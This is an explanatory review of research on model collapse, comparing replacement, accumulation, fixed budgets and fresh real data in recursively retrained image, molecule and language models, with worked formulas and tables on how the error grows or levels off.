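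A high FID can mean that the generated images are poor, too alike, or both. Precision and recall measure these two problems separately. Precision measures quality as the share of generated images that lie close to real ones. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. For precision, a generated image is close to a real one if it is nearer than that real image's fifth-nearest neighbour among the real images. Recall uses the same rule with the two sets swapped.

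### Better-looking samples, less variety

People who publish generated images usually pick the best ones, and most generators have a setting that similarly favours typical images. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and describe it with a number λ, which ranges from 0, where the generator produces only its most typical images, to 1, where it samples faithfully. For StyleGAN2, λ is the existing truncation setting. For DDPM, it depends on guidance, which pushes each image towards its label.

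With faithful sampling under replacement, FID rose while precision and recall both fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. With biased sampling, precision rose, but recall fell faster and FID still rose. At λ = 0.8, the digits were still legible after ten generations, but there was roughly one version of each.

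A bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples shows why. Biased sampling draws from a curve with λ times the fitted variance, so after t generations the expected variance is λᵗ times the original. At λ = 0.8, 11% of the variance is left after ten generations, however many samples each generation draws. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples per generation, reduces the variance far more slowly. But the shrinking variance also stops the mean from drifting, so the samples stay near the middle of the real data and still look good.

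### One curve, two readings

When the real photographs stayed in the face generator's training data, its output degraded more slowly but showed the same symptoms, including the cross-hatching. This run produced the disputed curve, in which FID roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues took it as evidence that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, took the same curve as evidence that "accumulating data avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it".

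The two teams used different definitions. Alemohammad and colleagues define a MAD loop as one in which the expected distance from real data grows with each generation. The theoretical part of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as error that grows to infinity. Error that keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts towards a limit meets the first definition but not the second.

The curve covers only about six generations, too few to establish a ceiling. It does show some loss of quality, since the model trained on photographs alone was the best in the series. A distinction that Alemohammad and others later adopted in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) fits the result better. They call the disorder "mitigated" if performance levels off below that of the first model, and "prevented" only if there is no such loss. They count loops that keep a fixed real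 dataset among those where mitigation is possible.

### New photographs in every generation

In the fresh data loop, the quality of the first model stopped mattering after a few generations. This held for bell curves in 100 dimensions and for the digit generator, which received 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones each generation. The digit generator's FID settled at the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real digits.

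Some synthetic data even helped, because a model's output carries information about real images that the next model will never see. For the mean of a bell curve, the size of this benefit follows from the set-up. Suppose each generation adds n new real samples, which make up a share f of its training set. If sampling is faithful and the variance stays near its true value, the loop eventually estimates the mean as precisely as one model would with

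n · (2 − f)

real samples. With 100 real and 900 synthetic samples, that is 190. So synthetic data from the latest model can at most double the value of the fresh data. Someone who had simply kept the old real samples would have 1,000 of them after ten generations.

Biased sampling limits the benefit further. In simulations with bell curves, there was then a threshold beyond which more synthetic data did harm, and the tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the real data grew. The reason is that biased sampling removes variance in every round while the fresh data restore some of it. The variance settles at about

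f / (1 − (1 − f) · λ)

times its true value. At λ = 0.8 this is 83% when half the data are fresh and 36% when a tenth are. Larger samples do not correct this error. When real data are scarce, random error is the bigger problem and synthetic data reduce it, but when they are plentiful the lost variance dominates. Alemohammad and colleagues tested the threshold only on bell curves.

### When the original photographs are enough

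Three months after Alemohammad and colleagues posted their results, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that a loop can be stable without any fresh real data. In their loop, each model trains on all the original real images and on r synthetic images for every real one. The synthetic images come only from the latest model, so the real share stays at 1/(1 + r) instead of falling towards zero as it does when synthetic images accumulate.

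Their theorem concerns the best model that a given type of network could become with unlimited real data. Let ε be the distance between that model's output and the real distribution. The loop is stable if

r · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

and the first model starts close enough to the best one. The constant α measures how sharply the likelihood, which training maximises, peaks at the best model. L limits how much the curvature of that peak can differ between similar images. If c is the left-hand side, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most about c/(1 − c), which is below one exactly when c is below 1/2. (The article's conclusion prints the limit as 1, apparently a slip.)

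If the network can represent the real data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition requires more than two thirds of the images to be real. If Lε/α is 0.5, more than three quarters must be real. The theorem guarantees that some starting distance is close enough but does not specify it.

These results assume unlimited samples. With finite samples, each round adds new error while the loop shrinks older errors. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the models stay near the best one without reaching it exactly.

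The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. Estimating the mean of a bell curve is a simple example. With unlimited samples, each round replaces the current mean with a weighted average of it and the true mean. This multiplies the error by r/(1 + r), which is below one for every finite r. Even at r = 9, with nine synthetic samples for each real one, the error falls by 10% per round, although the theorem doesn't guarantee stability for any r above 1/2. The proof allows for synthetic data that flatten the peak of the likelihood, whereas in this example they sharpen it. Bertrand and colleagues could show only that r must be finite for the loop to be stable, and they left open the gap between this requirement and their sufficient condition.

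Their experiments also went beyond the condition. They used EDM, a stronger diffusion model, on the face photographs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Synthetic images per real image | CIFAR-10 | Faces, 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Stable | Stable |
| 1 | Stable | FID may diverge |
| No real images | Diverges | Diverges |

A stable FID did not mean that nothing changed. At every ratio, EDM's precision fell over the rounds while its recall rose.

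Each of these models started from its predecessor's weights. This matters because training a neural network can end at many local optima, and the theorem describes only what happens near one of them. It assumes that each round moves to the optimum closest to the previous model. A network that starts from random weights could end up at a different optimum, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

In the experiments, the first model was trained on real photographs, and that training carried over into the starting weights of later models. Each round on CIFAR-10 added training equal to 20 passes through the real dataset, and at least half of the images in the mixed loops were real. Alemohammad and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so each could learn only from its own generation's mixture. In their face experiment, the share of real images also shrank, and the generator was of a different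 kind. Neither paper isolates the effect of the starting weights, so the stable EDM runs do not show that the face generator would have been stable with a larger share of real images.

### From new images to copies

A generator can also fail by copying its training images. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch under replacement, starting with 1,024 to 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10. The average distance from a generated image to the most similar image in its model's training set fell almost exponentially over the generations. With 32,768 photographs, the first models produced new images and later ones only copied, while with 1,024 the models copied from the start.

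After the first generation, the models copy synthetic images. The early models in the large loops therefore did not leak photographs, but the later ones stopped producing anything new.

Shi and colleagues attribute the change to clumping. The generated images gather into many tight clusters spread over nearly the same range as before, which makes the next training set easier to memorise. Variance hardly falls, so it would not reveal the problem. The entropy of the training set, which they estimate from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour, drops sharply and had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of their copying measure. Some of this correlation is expected because both quantities are based on distances between neighbouring images. Shi and colleagues do not explain why the clumping begins.

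One proposed remedy is to choose training images that are far apart. The greedy version starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the candidate most distant from everything chosen so far. A less strict version accepts any image whose distance from the chosen ones exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold until the set is full. Under a fixed budget, FID at the eighth generation was 75.7 with random selection and 44.7 with greedy selection.

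Much of this gain probably came from real photographs. They lie outside the clusters, so the method tends to select them, even though it doesn't identify which images are real. In the face experiment, 65% of the images selected in the eighth generation were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection. But spacing also helps when no real images are available. In a test under replacement, the team generated twice as many images as it started with and trained on all or some of them. FID was 49.5 with all of them, 38.2 with the most widely spaced 80%, and 56.0 with only 20%.

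They also tried one round with fresh data. A model trained on 32,768 real photographs had an FID of 28.0. They then added 10,000 new photographs and 10,000 synthetic images to the pool and trained on 40,000 images from it. Random selection worsened the FID to 30.8 despite the new photographs, while spaced selection improved it to 27.5. They did not report results for a model trained on all 42,768 real photographs, so it is unclear whether the synthetic images helped.

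Copying also increased when the loop kept its old data. Those runs lasted fewer than ten generations, and Shi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the decline would have levelled off.

### Where the loop settles

In *Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) set upper and lower bounds on how far diffusion models drift when every round includes fresh data. In a second paper, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), they worked out where the drift ends if the share of fresh data, f, stays constant.

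They begin with a model that learns perfectly. It still makes one error, because diffusion models stop removing noise slightly early, at a time t₀ above zero, where the calculation would otherwise become unstable. Each image keeps a trace of noise, the next model learns that trace as part of the data, and its own output adds more. Fresh data dilute the noise, and the loop converges to

p∞ = f · [U₁ + (1 − f) · U₂ + (1 − f)² · U₃ + …]

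where U₁ is the real distribution after one dose of noise, U₂ after two, and so on. With half the data fresh, half of the final distribution has had one dose, a quarter two and an eighth three. The average number of doses is 1/f, so it rises to ten when a tenth of the data are fresh. The final distribution does not depend on the first model, as Alemohammad and colleagues had observed with digits.

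The noise does the most harm to fine structure. Khelifa and colleagues describe a distribution as a sum of components of increasing degree. Low degrees capture its mean and variance, and high degrees capture details such as tails and separate peaks. A component of degree k ends up multiplied by

f · e^(−k·t₀/2) / (1 − (1 − f) · e^(−k·t₀/2))

The table applies this formula with t₀ = 0.01, a value chosen for illustration.

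| Fresh share | Left of a degree-2 component | Left of a degree-20 component |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |

More fresh data reduce the loss but cannot remove it while the stopping time t₀ stays fixed. If developers moved t₀ closer to zero with each generation, the accumulated noise would disappear in the long run, even if only a small share of the data were fresh. In practice, the instability near zero limits how fast they can do this.

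Real models also make learning errors, which accumulate too. If each round adds an error of at most δ and t₀ is very small, the loop ends within about 3.4δ of the ideal limit when half the data are fresh, and within about 19.5δ when a tenth are. Over eight generations on CIFAR-10, the generated images lost fine detail, most quickly when little of the data was fresh. Leftover noise would have added fine grain instead, so Khelifa and colleagues attribute the blurring to errors in the learned model, which moving the stopping time closer to zero would not fix.

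## Keeping the old data and adding the new

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* provides the main evidence for accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared accumulation with replacement in language models, molecule generators and image generators. When they kept the old data, test error rose much less or not at all. Their proof for linear regression shows why the error levels off.

### Short stories, molecules and faces

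The language models were trained on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories written at a kindergarten reading level. Even very small models can learn to write such stories coherently, which made it practical to pretrain a new model from random weights in every generation. The team used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. Each model made one pass through its training data and then generated a new dataset the size of TinyStories. The next model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

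The table gives the test loss on held-out stories. The sampling temperature was 1 except where noted.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

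Under replacement, the loss rose by similar amounts at every model size. By the tenth generation, the GPT-2 model's perplexity had risen from 6 to 18 at temperature 1, and to about 19,000 at temperature 0.3. Under accumulation, the temperature made almost no difference within four generations.

The loss fell under accumulation, but this doesn't mean that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new. By the fourth generation, a model under accumulation trains on four times as much text as the first model did, for four times as many steps. To control for this, the team repeated the replacement runs with purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate, and GPT-2's fourth-generation loss was 2.18. The larger amount of text therefore explains about a third of the gap between replacement (2.39) and accumulation (1.74), and the rest comes from keeping the older data.

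Training runs on a fifth of the stories suggest that the loss fell because of the extra training steps. One pass over the real stories gave a loss of 2.56, and one pass over the fourth generation's accumulated data gave 2.28. Three passes over the same real stories gave 1.99 with fewer training steps than the accumulated data required, so repeating the real stories improved the model more than adding synthetic ones did.

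GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in these runs were also synthetic and count as real only because they came from outside the loop. These simple stories probably contain far fewer rare facts and words than web text does, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether accumulation preserves the tail of the distribution.

The molecule experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. The team trained it on 40,000 examples and ran the loop for eight generations. The test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, almost all of the damage occurred in the first model trained on synthetic data, so the errors did not compound steadily across generations.

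The team also trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. It can then generate new pictures from random codes. When generated pictures replaced the earlier data, the error rose quickly until the model could make only one kind of face. When they were added to the earlier data, the error still rose, but far more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

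The models trained on accumulated data could still rebuild real photographs of people with glasses and hats, but they had mostly stopped generating these features. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that the features had come to occupy a smaller part of the space of codes, so random codes rarely produced them. Because the models rarely generate glasses, the next training set contains fewer of them, and this is how the tail of a distribution gets lost. The face experiment therefore suggests that accumulation can keep the error low and still lose rare items.

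### Why the error stops growing

The proof builds on *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024), which analysed linear regression under replacement. Each example has d input numbers, x, and one output, y. The true rule is y = x·w* + noise, where w* is a list of d weights and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². A batch has T examples. Their inputs form the rows of a matrix X, and their outputs form a list Y. The least-squares estimate of the weights is

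ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Under accumulation, the estimate develops as follows:

1. The first model fits the real outputs, which are Xw* + E₁, where E₁ is the list of noise terms. Its estimate is ŵ₁ = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE₁.
2. Each model then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size. A fit to batch n alone would give the previous model's weights plus a new error, ŵₙ₋₁ + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀEₙ.
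3. Because every batch has the same inputs, a fit to all n batches equals the average of n separate fits. The n − 1 older fits average to ŵₙ₋₁, since the previous model trained on exactly those batches. The new batch has a weight of 1/n, and it differs from ŵₙ₋₁ only by its own noise. The new estimate is therefore ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀEₙ/n.

Adding up these steps gives

ŵₙ = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ · (E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n)

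The test error here is the expected squared distance between ŵₙ and w*. This is the average squared error of the predictions, beyond the noise that no model could predict, when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The noise in a single batch contributes σ²d/(T − d − 1), provided that T is at least d + 2. The noise terms of different generations are independent, so their squared contributions add up, and dividing a noise term by i divides its squared contribution by i²:

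error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations there are.

Under replacement, the new batch has full weight, so every generation adds the same error and the factor is n. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered purely synthetic datasets that grow, with i batches in generation i, all from the latest model. Averaging over i batches divides the noise's squared contribution by i, so the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, about as fast as the logarithm of n. Accumulation does better with the same amount of training data because only one batch in i contains new noise.

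### A worked example

Suppose there are ten inputs and 111 examples per batch, and the noise has variance 1. One batch of real data then gives an error of 10/(111 − 10 − 1) = 0.1. The table shows how the error changes. The last column is for someone who collects a new batch of real data each time and trains on all the batches.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing synthetic sets | Accumulation | Only real data |
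|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.146 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

Accumulation stops the decay, but it doesn't bring the gain that real data would. The tenth model under accumulation trains on 1,110 examples. If they were all real, its error would be about 17 times smaller. Instead, the 999 synthetic examples leave its error slightly higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that all the synthetic samples in such loops derive from one fixed batch of real data. They can repeat the information in that batch, with added noise, but they can't extend it.

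In this theory, more synthetic data never lowers the error, but the TinyStories loss fell. The formula describes a model that fits its data perfectly every time. The TinyStories models had seen each story only once and still had much to learn from further training, which the theory leaves out.

Replacing the old data can make a model worse than a rule that ignores its inputs and always predicts zero. Dohmatob and colleagues use this rule as a baseline, and its error is the sum of the squared true weights. If that sum is 1, the model in the example is no better than the baseline by the tenth generation and worse from then on.

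### Beyond linear regression

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the limit to exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes bell curves, Poisson distributions and logistic regression. They showed that with large batches, the estimates in all these models behave as they do in linear regression. Each generation adds an independent, normally distributed error, and accumulating the data divides the error from generation i by i, so the limit doesn't need to be calculated separately for each model.

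Statistical efficiency is the fraction of the real data that would, if used alone, give an equally precise estimate. Under accumulation, efficiency never falls below 6/π², or about 61%. Under replacement, the nth model's efficiency is 1/n, so the tenth model is only as good as one trained on a tenth of the real data. The same factors apply to cross-entropy once the part that no model could avoid is subtracted.

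Dey and Donoho argue that the result is relevant to language models because a language model's last layer is a form of logistic regression, which predicts the next token from features computed by the earlier layers. But their theorem assumes fixed features, while a language model trained from scratch relearns them in each generation. They tested classifiers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using fixed features from four networks already trained on other images. Test loss rose under accumulation too, but more slowly than under replacement. Training stopped early, so the classifiers were not the exact estimates that the theorem describes.

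Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, pointed out another limitation of the theorem. The theorem fixes the number of generations and then lets the batch size go to infinity, so it can't describe a loop that runs with batches of limited size until hardly any of the data are real. They proved that in such a loop, all the estimates are likely to stay close to the truth if the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters and some related conditions hold. The batch size needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

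Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models that break these conditions and collapse, meaning that they end up far from the true distribution, even though nobody discards any data. In one construction, the first model is an excellent fit, but the second already has a fixed probability of being badly wrong. In another, larger batches only delay the failure, and the delay can grow arbitrarily slowly with the batch size. Both kinds of model work well when trained on real data alone. These examples disprove the general claim that keeping the old data is always enough to prevent collapse. They are artificial, though, and Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

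Kazdan and colleagues applied accumulation to the same kinds of model that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. For a single bell curve with n samples per generation, they proved that the expected variance settles at

σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where σ₀² is the variance of the real distribution. With 100 samples per generation, 98.4% of the variance remains on average, no matter how long the loop runs, whereas under replacement the variance shrinks towards zero. The expected squared error of the mean settles at 0.0164σ₀², which is 1.64 times its first value and so very close to the limit for regression.

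They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's set of about 12,500 instructions and responses. Over ten generations, the test loss rose when new data replaced the old and stayed low when the data accumulated. These models are far larger than the ones that wrote children's stories, but fine-tuning is a milder test than pretraining because the models had already learned from trillions of tokens of other text.

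### Training on a sample of everything

Kazdan and colleagues tested the fixed budget, in which each model trains on a random sample of constant size, in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimates, linear regression, fine-tuning Gemma 2, and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, test loss was higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off, and they describe the decline in performance as "slow and gradual rather than explosive".

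Dey and Donoho were less sure that the error levels off under a fixed budget. They simulated a million runs in which each generation estimates the centre of a bell curve from the median of its sample. After 100 generations, the error had flattened out above the limit for accumulation, but they could not tell whether it would converge or keep growing very slowly.

For large batches, one can calculate that it converges. The average of a random sample differs slightly from the average of the whole pool, and the expected square of this difference approaches the first model's error as the pool grows. The model's output carries the difference back into the pool, but the new output makes up an ever smaller part of the pool. Adding all the contributions gives a final error of

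π²/2 − 2 ≈ 2.93

times the first model's error. In the tenth generation the factor is 2.65, compared with 1.55 under accumulation and 10 under replacement. A fixed budget requires no more training than replacement does, so keeping old data is worthwhile even for developers who can't afford to train on all of it.

These figures are average errors, and the results are worse for rare items. A document that occurs once in the real data is in every training set under accumulation, but under a fixed budget it has only a 10% chance of being in the tenth model's sample.

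When the training budget is fixed, the number and the share of real examples both fall as the loop repeats, so the loop can't show which matters more. Kazdan and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning the smallest Gemma 2 model once on each of many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. The number and the share both had a statistically significant effect on test loss. Considered alone, the number explained 59% of the variation, and the share explained 34%.

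Synthetic examples helped only when real ones were scarce. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it, and removing all the synthetic examples sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) similarly reports that mixed data generally give a higher error than the same amount of real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

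The benefit for small datasets may not carry over to an actual shortage of data. The model that wrote the synthetic examples had trained on HelpSteer2, so its output could contain information from real examples left out of the small mixtures. A developer with only a few hundred real examples would have a weaker generator.

### New inputs and unequal batches

The regression proof assumes that each generation labels the same inputs again and adds a batch of the same size. Neither assumption is important for the result, as long as each batch has more examples than the model has weights.

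With new inputs in every generation, the noise in generation i contributes

σ²d / (i · (iT − d − 1))

to the error. This is slightly less than before, because the pool contains a greater variety of inputs. In the worked example, the error after ten generations would be 0.151, compared with 0.155 when the inputs repeat.

The inputs matter much more when a batch has fewer examples than there are weights, so that even noiseless data can't determine the rule. Dohmatob and colleagues studied this case under replacement. With half as many examples as weights and no noise, the first model recovers a rule with about half the squared length of the true one. Later generations lose nothing more if they reuse the same inputs, but with new inputs each generation loses about half of the remaining squared length, and 99.9% is gone after ten generations. Accumulation would also prevent this further loss.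 The first model's rule already fits every later batch exactly, so fitting all the data with the smallest possible weights gives the same rule again.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that, for bell curves, the expected squared error of the mean at most doubles, whatever the batch sizes and even if all the later data are synthetic. A new batch of m samples that brings the total to N adds σ²m/N² to this error. The error comes closest to doubling when a large real batch is followed by very many small synthetic ones. Large synthetic batches add less error because their noise averages out. If each one is twice the size of all the data before it, the error rises by only a third.

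This makes one negative finding on accumulation puzzling. In an early experiment, Martínez and colleagues found that an image generator deteriorated quickly even though they kept the old data. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the deterioration seems to have happened only when each synthetic batch was twice the size of all the earlier data combined. An error that is always in the same direction could explain that result, but random noise cannot.

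### Errors that do not average out

All these limits depend on the noise having an average of zero. Suppose instead that every model's output is off by the same amount b, in the same direction. Under replacement, the total shift after n generations is (n − 1) · b. Under accumulation, generation i adds only b/i, so the total is

b · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This is 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after a hundred, and it keeps growing slowly without limit. The sum of 1/i² converges and the sum of 1/i does not, so accumulating data keeps the random error bounded but only slows the growth of the systematic error.

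Larger batches, however, make systematic errors build up faster. When each synthetic batch is twice the size of the existing pool, it makes up two thirds of the new pool and shifts the average by two thirds of b. The drift is then almost as fast as under replacement, which would explain what Martínez and colleagues saw.

Kazdan and colleagues proved that this drift occurs in kernel density estimates, whose bumps spread the data a little further each generation, as in Borji's experiment. If the width of the bumps stays fixed, the variance of the pool grows with the sum of 1/i, and the test loss eventually diverges even under accumulation, though very slowly. In some runs, the loss fell at first because the bumps were too narrow at the start and the extra spread filled gaps between the data points.

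Statisticians normally narrow the bumps as data accumulate, making their width proportional to the number of points raised to the power −1/5. With this rule, the total added variance stays below about 3.1 times what the first generation adds, and the drift stops. Someone who retrains a language model has no equally simple way to shrink its systematic errors from one generation to the next.

Sampling at a low temperature also introduces systematic error, because it favours common words in every generation. This may be why the language model in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* kept getting worse at temperature 0.7 even though the old data was kept. More generally, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) concludes that biased estimates speed up collapse, which it attributes to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

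Selection can also introduce bias, which the theorems assume is absent. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines a procedure that selects the variables that seem relevant, then fits a regression to those alone. Accumulation keeps this procedure's error bounded only if selection keeps the relevant variables. If one of them ranks too low in the pooled data, the procedure drops it, and a better fit to the remaining variables cannot make up for the loss.

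Filters that choose documents could cause similar damage if they consistently reject unusual text, but they could also remove the models' mistakes before the next model learns them. Kazdan and colleagues expect filtering to help on balance. They call their own experiments pessimistic because they ignored data quality, while developers filter their data heavily.

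## How little outside data prevents collapse

In the theory of accumulation, later models never become more accurate than the first one, because all their data derive from the same real batch. New real data can change that, and several groups have calculated how much a loop needs. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 with Di Sarra as a fourth author) drew press attention for showing that, in some simple models, one outside data point per generation prevents collapse, however much synthetic data is used with it. But a model that has not collapsed can still be very inaccurate.

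### Why a closed loop collapses

The models belong to exponential families, which give each possible data point s the probability

f(s) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_Dφ_D(s)) / Z

The functions φ measure features of the data point. The parameters θ set how much each feature raises or lowers the probability, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A coin flip has one feature, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A bell curve has two features: the number and its square.

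Under replacement, Jangjoo and colleagues fit each model by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. In an exponential family, the fitted model's expected value for each feature equals that feature's average in the data. For example, if 60% of the coin flips in the training data were heads, the model gives heads a probability of 60%.

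As in the model that only counts items, this probability then moves at random from one generation to the next, with no expected change, which makes it a martingale. A martingale with a limited range must eventually settle, and this one can settle only at all heads or all tails. The same argument covers models with many features.

A collapsed model can still produce different outputs. One test case was the Ising model, a physics model of magnets in which each of N "spins" points up or down. When its only parameter tilts all the spins the same way, every sample ends up entirely up or entirely down. With a second parameter for interactions between spins, the number pointing up can also freeze at an intermediate value. Every sample of 20 spins might then have exactly 12 pointing up, but which 12 still varies, because the loop removes variety only from the total, which the parameters control.

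Models with more parameters lose variety faster. With M synthetic points per generation, entropy falls by about D/(2M) per generation on average. (The preprint gives twice this rate, apparently because it omits a factor of one half.)

### One outside point in every generation

Suppose each generation's training data contains M synthetic points and m outside points. The well-known "one data point" refers to m = 1, which means one outside point per generation, not one in total.

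It seems odd that a single point could matter among a billion synthetic ones. It pulls the parameters towards the truth by only about 1/M of the distance. But the sampling noise also shrinks as M grows, and its variance per generation is proportional to 1/M. Over M generations, the pull and the noise both add up to an amount that does not depend on M. More synthetic data therefore slow the whole process down without changing where it ends. In the long run, the parameters wander with the distribution

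p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ)^(2u) · e^(−2m · KL(q, θ))

The distribution of the outside data is q, and KL(q, θ) measures how much worse the model predicts those data than q does. The term p₀ is a prior belief about the parameters, and u is 1 if the method uses a prior and 0 if not. The model collapses when this distribution cannot be scaled to add up to one, because the parameters then move to extreme values.

To test the formula, Jangjoo and colleagues ran an Ising model with ten spins for ten million generations. Each generation had 50 synthetic samples and one outside sample with two spins up and eight down. The tilt parameter varied as predicted and never froze.

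The formula also shows that, without a prior, training with m outside data points per generation eventually leaves the parameters spread about as widely as if they had been estimated from 2m real points. This matches the result for the fresh data loop in image generators, where mixing in synthetic data could at most double the value of the new real data.

For a fair coin with one real flip per generation, the formula implies that the model's probability of heads eventually becomes equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The model has not collapsed, but its probability is almost useless as an estimate of the coin's. The model's estimates are worse for rare items. If an item makes up 1% of the real data, and each generation has one real data point and a very large synthetic sample, the model gives the item less than a tenth of its true frequency about 89% of the time. Keeping the typical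 error to a tenth of the true frequency would take about 5,000 real data points per generation.

The outside data must also vary. If someone adds the same flip, heads, in every generation, the coin model ends at all heads. The repeated point in the Ising test prevented collapse because it contained spins of both kinds.

### What a prior preserves

In some models, a prior belief about the parameters, p₀, can replace the outside data point. Fitting then maximises the probability of the data multiplied by p₀, which pulls the parameters towards values that seemed plausible beforehand. Many common penalties on large parameters have the same effect.

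But with a prior and no outside data, the long-run distribution is the square of the prior, which contains no information from the original data. In another Ising test, the priors were bell curves centred on zero with a variance of 2. The parameters eventually fluctuated around zero with a variance of 1, and would have done so whatever real data the first model was trained on. Jangjoo and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood amplifies biases in the initial data, while priors bring out biases in the method.

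A prior can also fail to prevent collapse. The preprint gives the example of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls per hour, with a prior that favours small averages. Without outside data, the estimated average falls to zero and stays there. One outside count per generation prevents this, but the prior still pulls the estimate down. With m outside counts per generation and a prior of strength λ, the estimate averages m/(m + λ) times the true value, or half the true value when m and λ are both 1.

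### Claims about chatbots

King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), went further, saying that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases" and that a prior belief does too. It also suggested that the work could prevent a rise in chatbot hallucinations. Roudi, one of the researchers, mentioned ChatGPT and self-driving cars and said computer scientists would have the tools to prevent collapse.

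The preprint's simulations with outside data used ten spins or a single Poisson count, and models with at most two parameters, and none measured hallucinations. According to the preprint, the effect of a prior or of outside data depends on the model, the prior and the data, and large neural networks operate in a very different regime. Foffano, in *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the physics institute ICTP, also describes the models as different from realistic neural networks.

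The only reported test outside exponential families used restricted Boltzmann machines. These are small neural networks with a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. Because of the hidden units, the distribution of the visible data is generally not in an exponential family, so the theorem does not cover it. King's College London reports evidence of a similar phenomenon in these machines but gives no figures on how accurate they remained. The group hopes to test larger neural networks.

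### Growing the synthetic data instead

If no real data return, a loop can still avoid collapse by generating more data each time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* analyses this under replacement. Let c_t be the size of the t-th synthetic dataset relative to the original real one. When the model estimates the mean of a bell curve with known variance, its error grows from the first model's error by the factor

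1 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + 1/c₃ + …

The sum stays finite only if the datasets grow faster than linearly, for example as t^(1+s) with s above zero. The table shows what different growth rates require and achieve.

| Relative size of the t-th synthetic dataset | Size of the tenth | Long-run error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| t | 10 | Unlimited |
| t^1.1 | 13 | 11.6 |
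| t² | 100 | 2.6 |
| 2^t | 1,024 | 2.0 |

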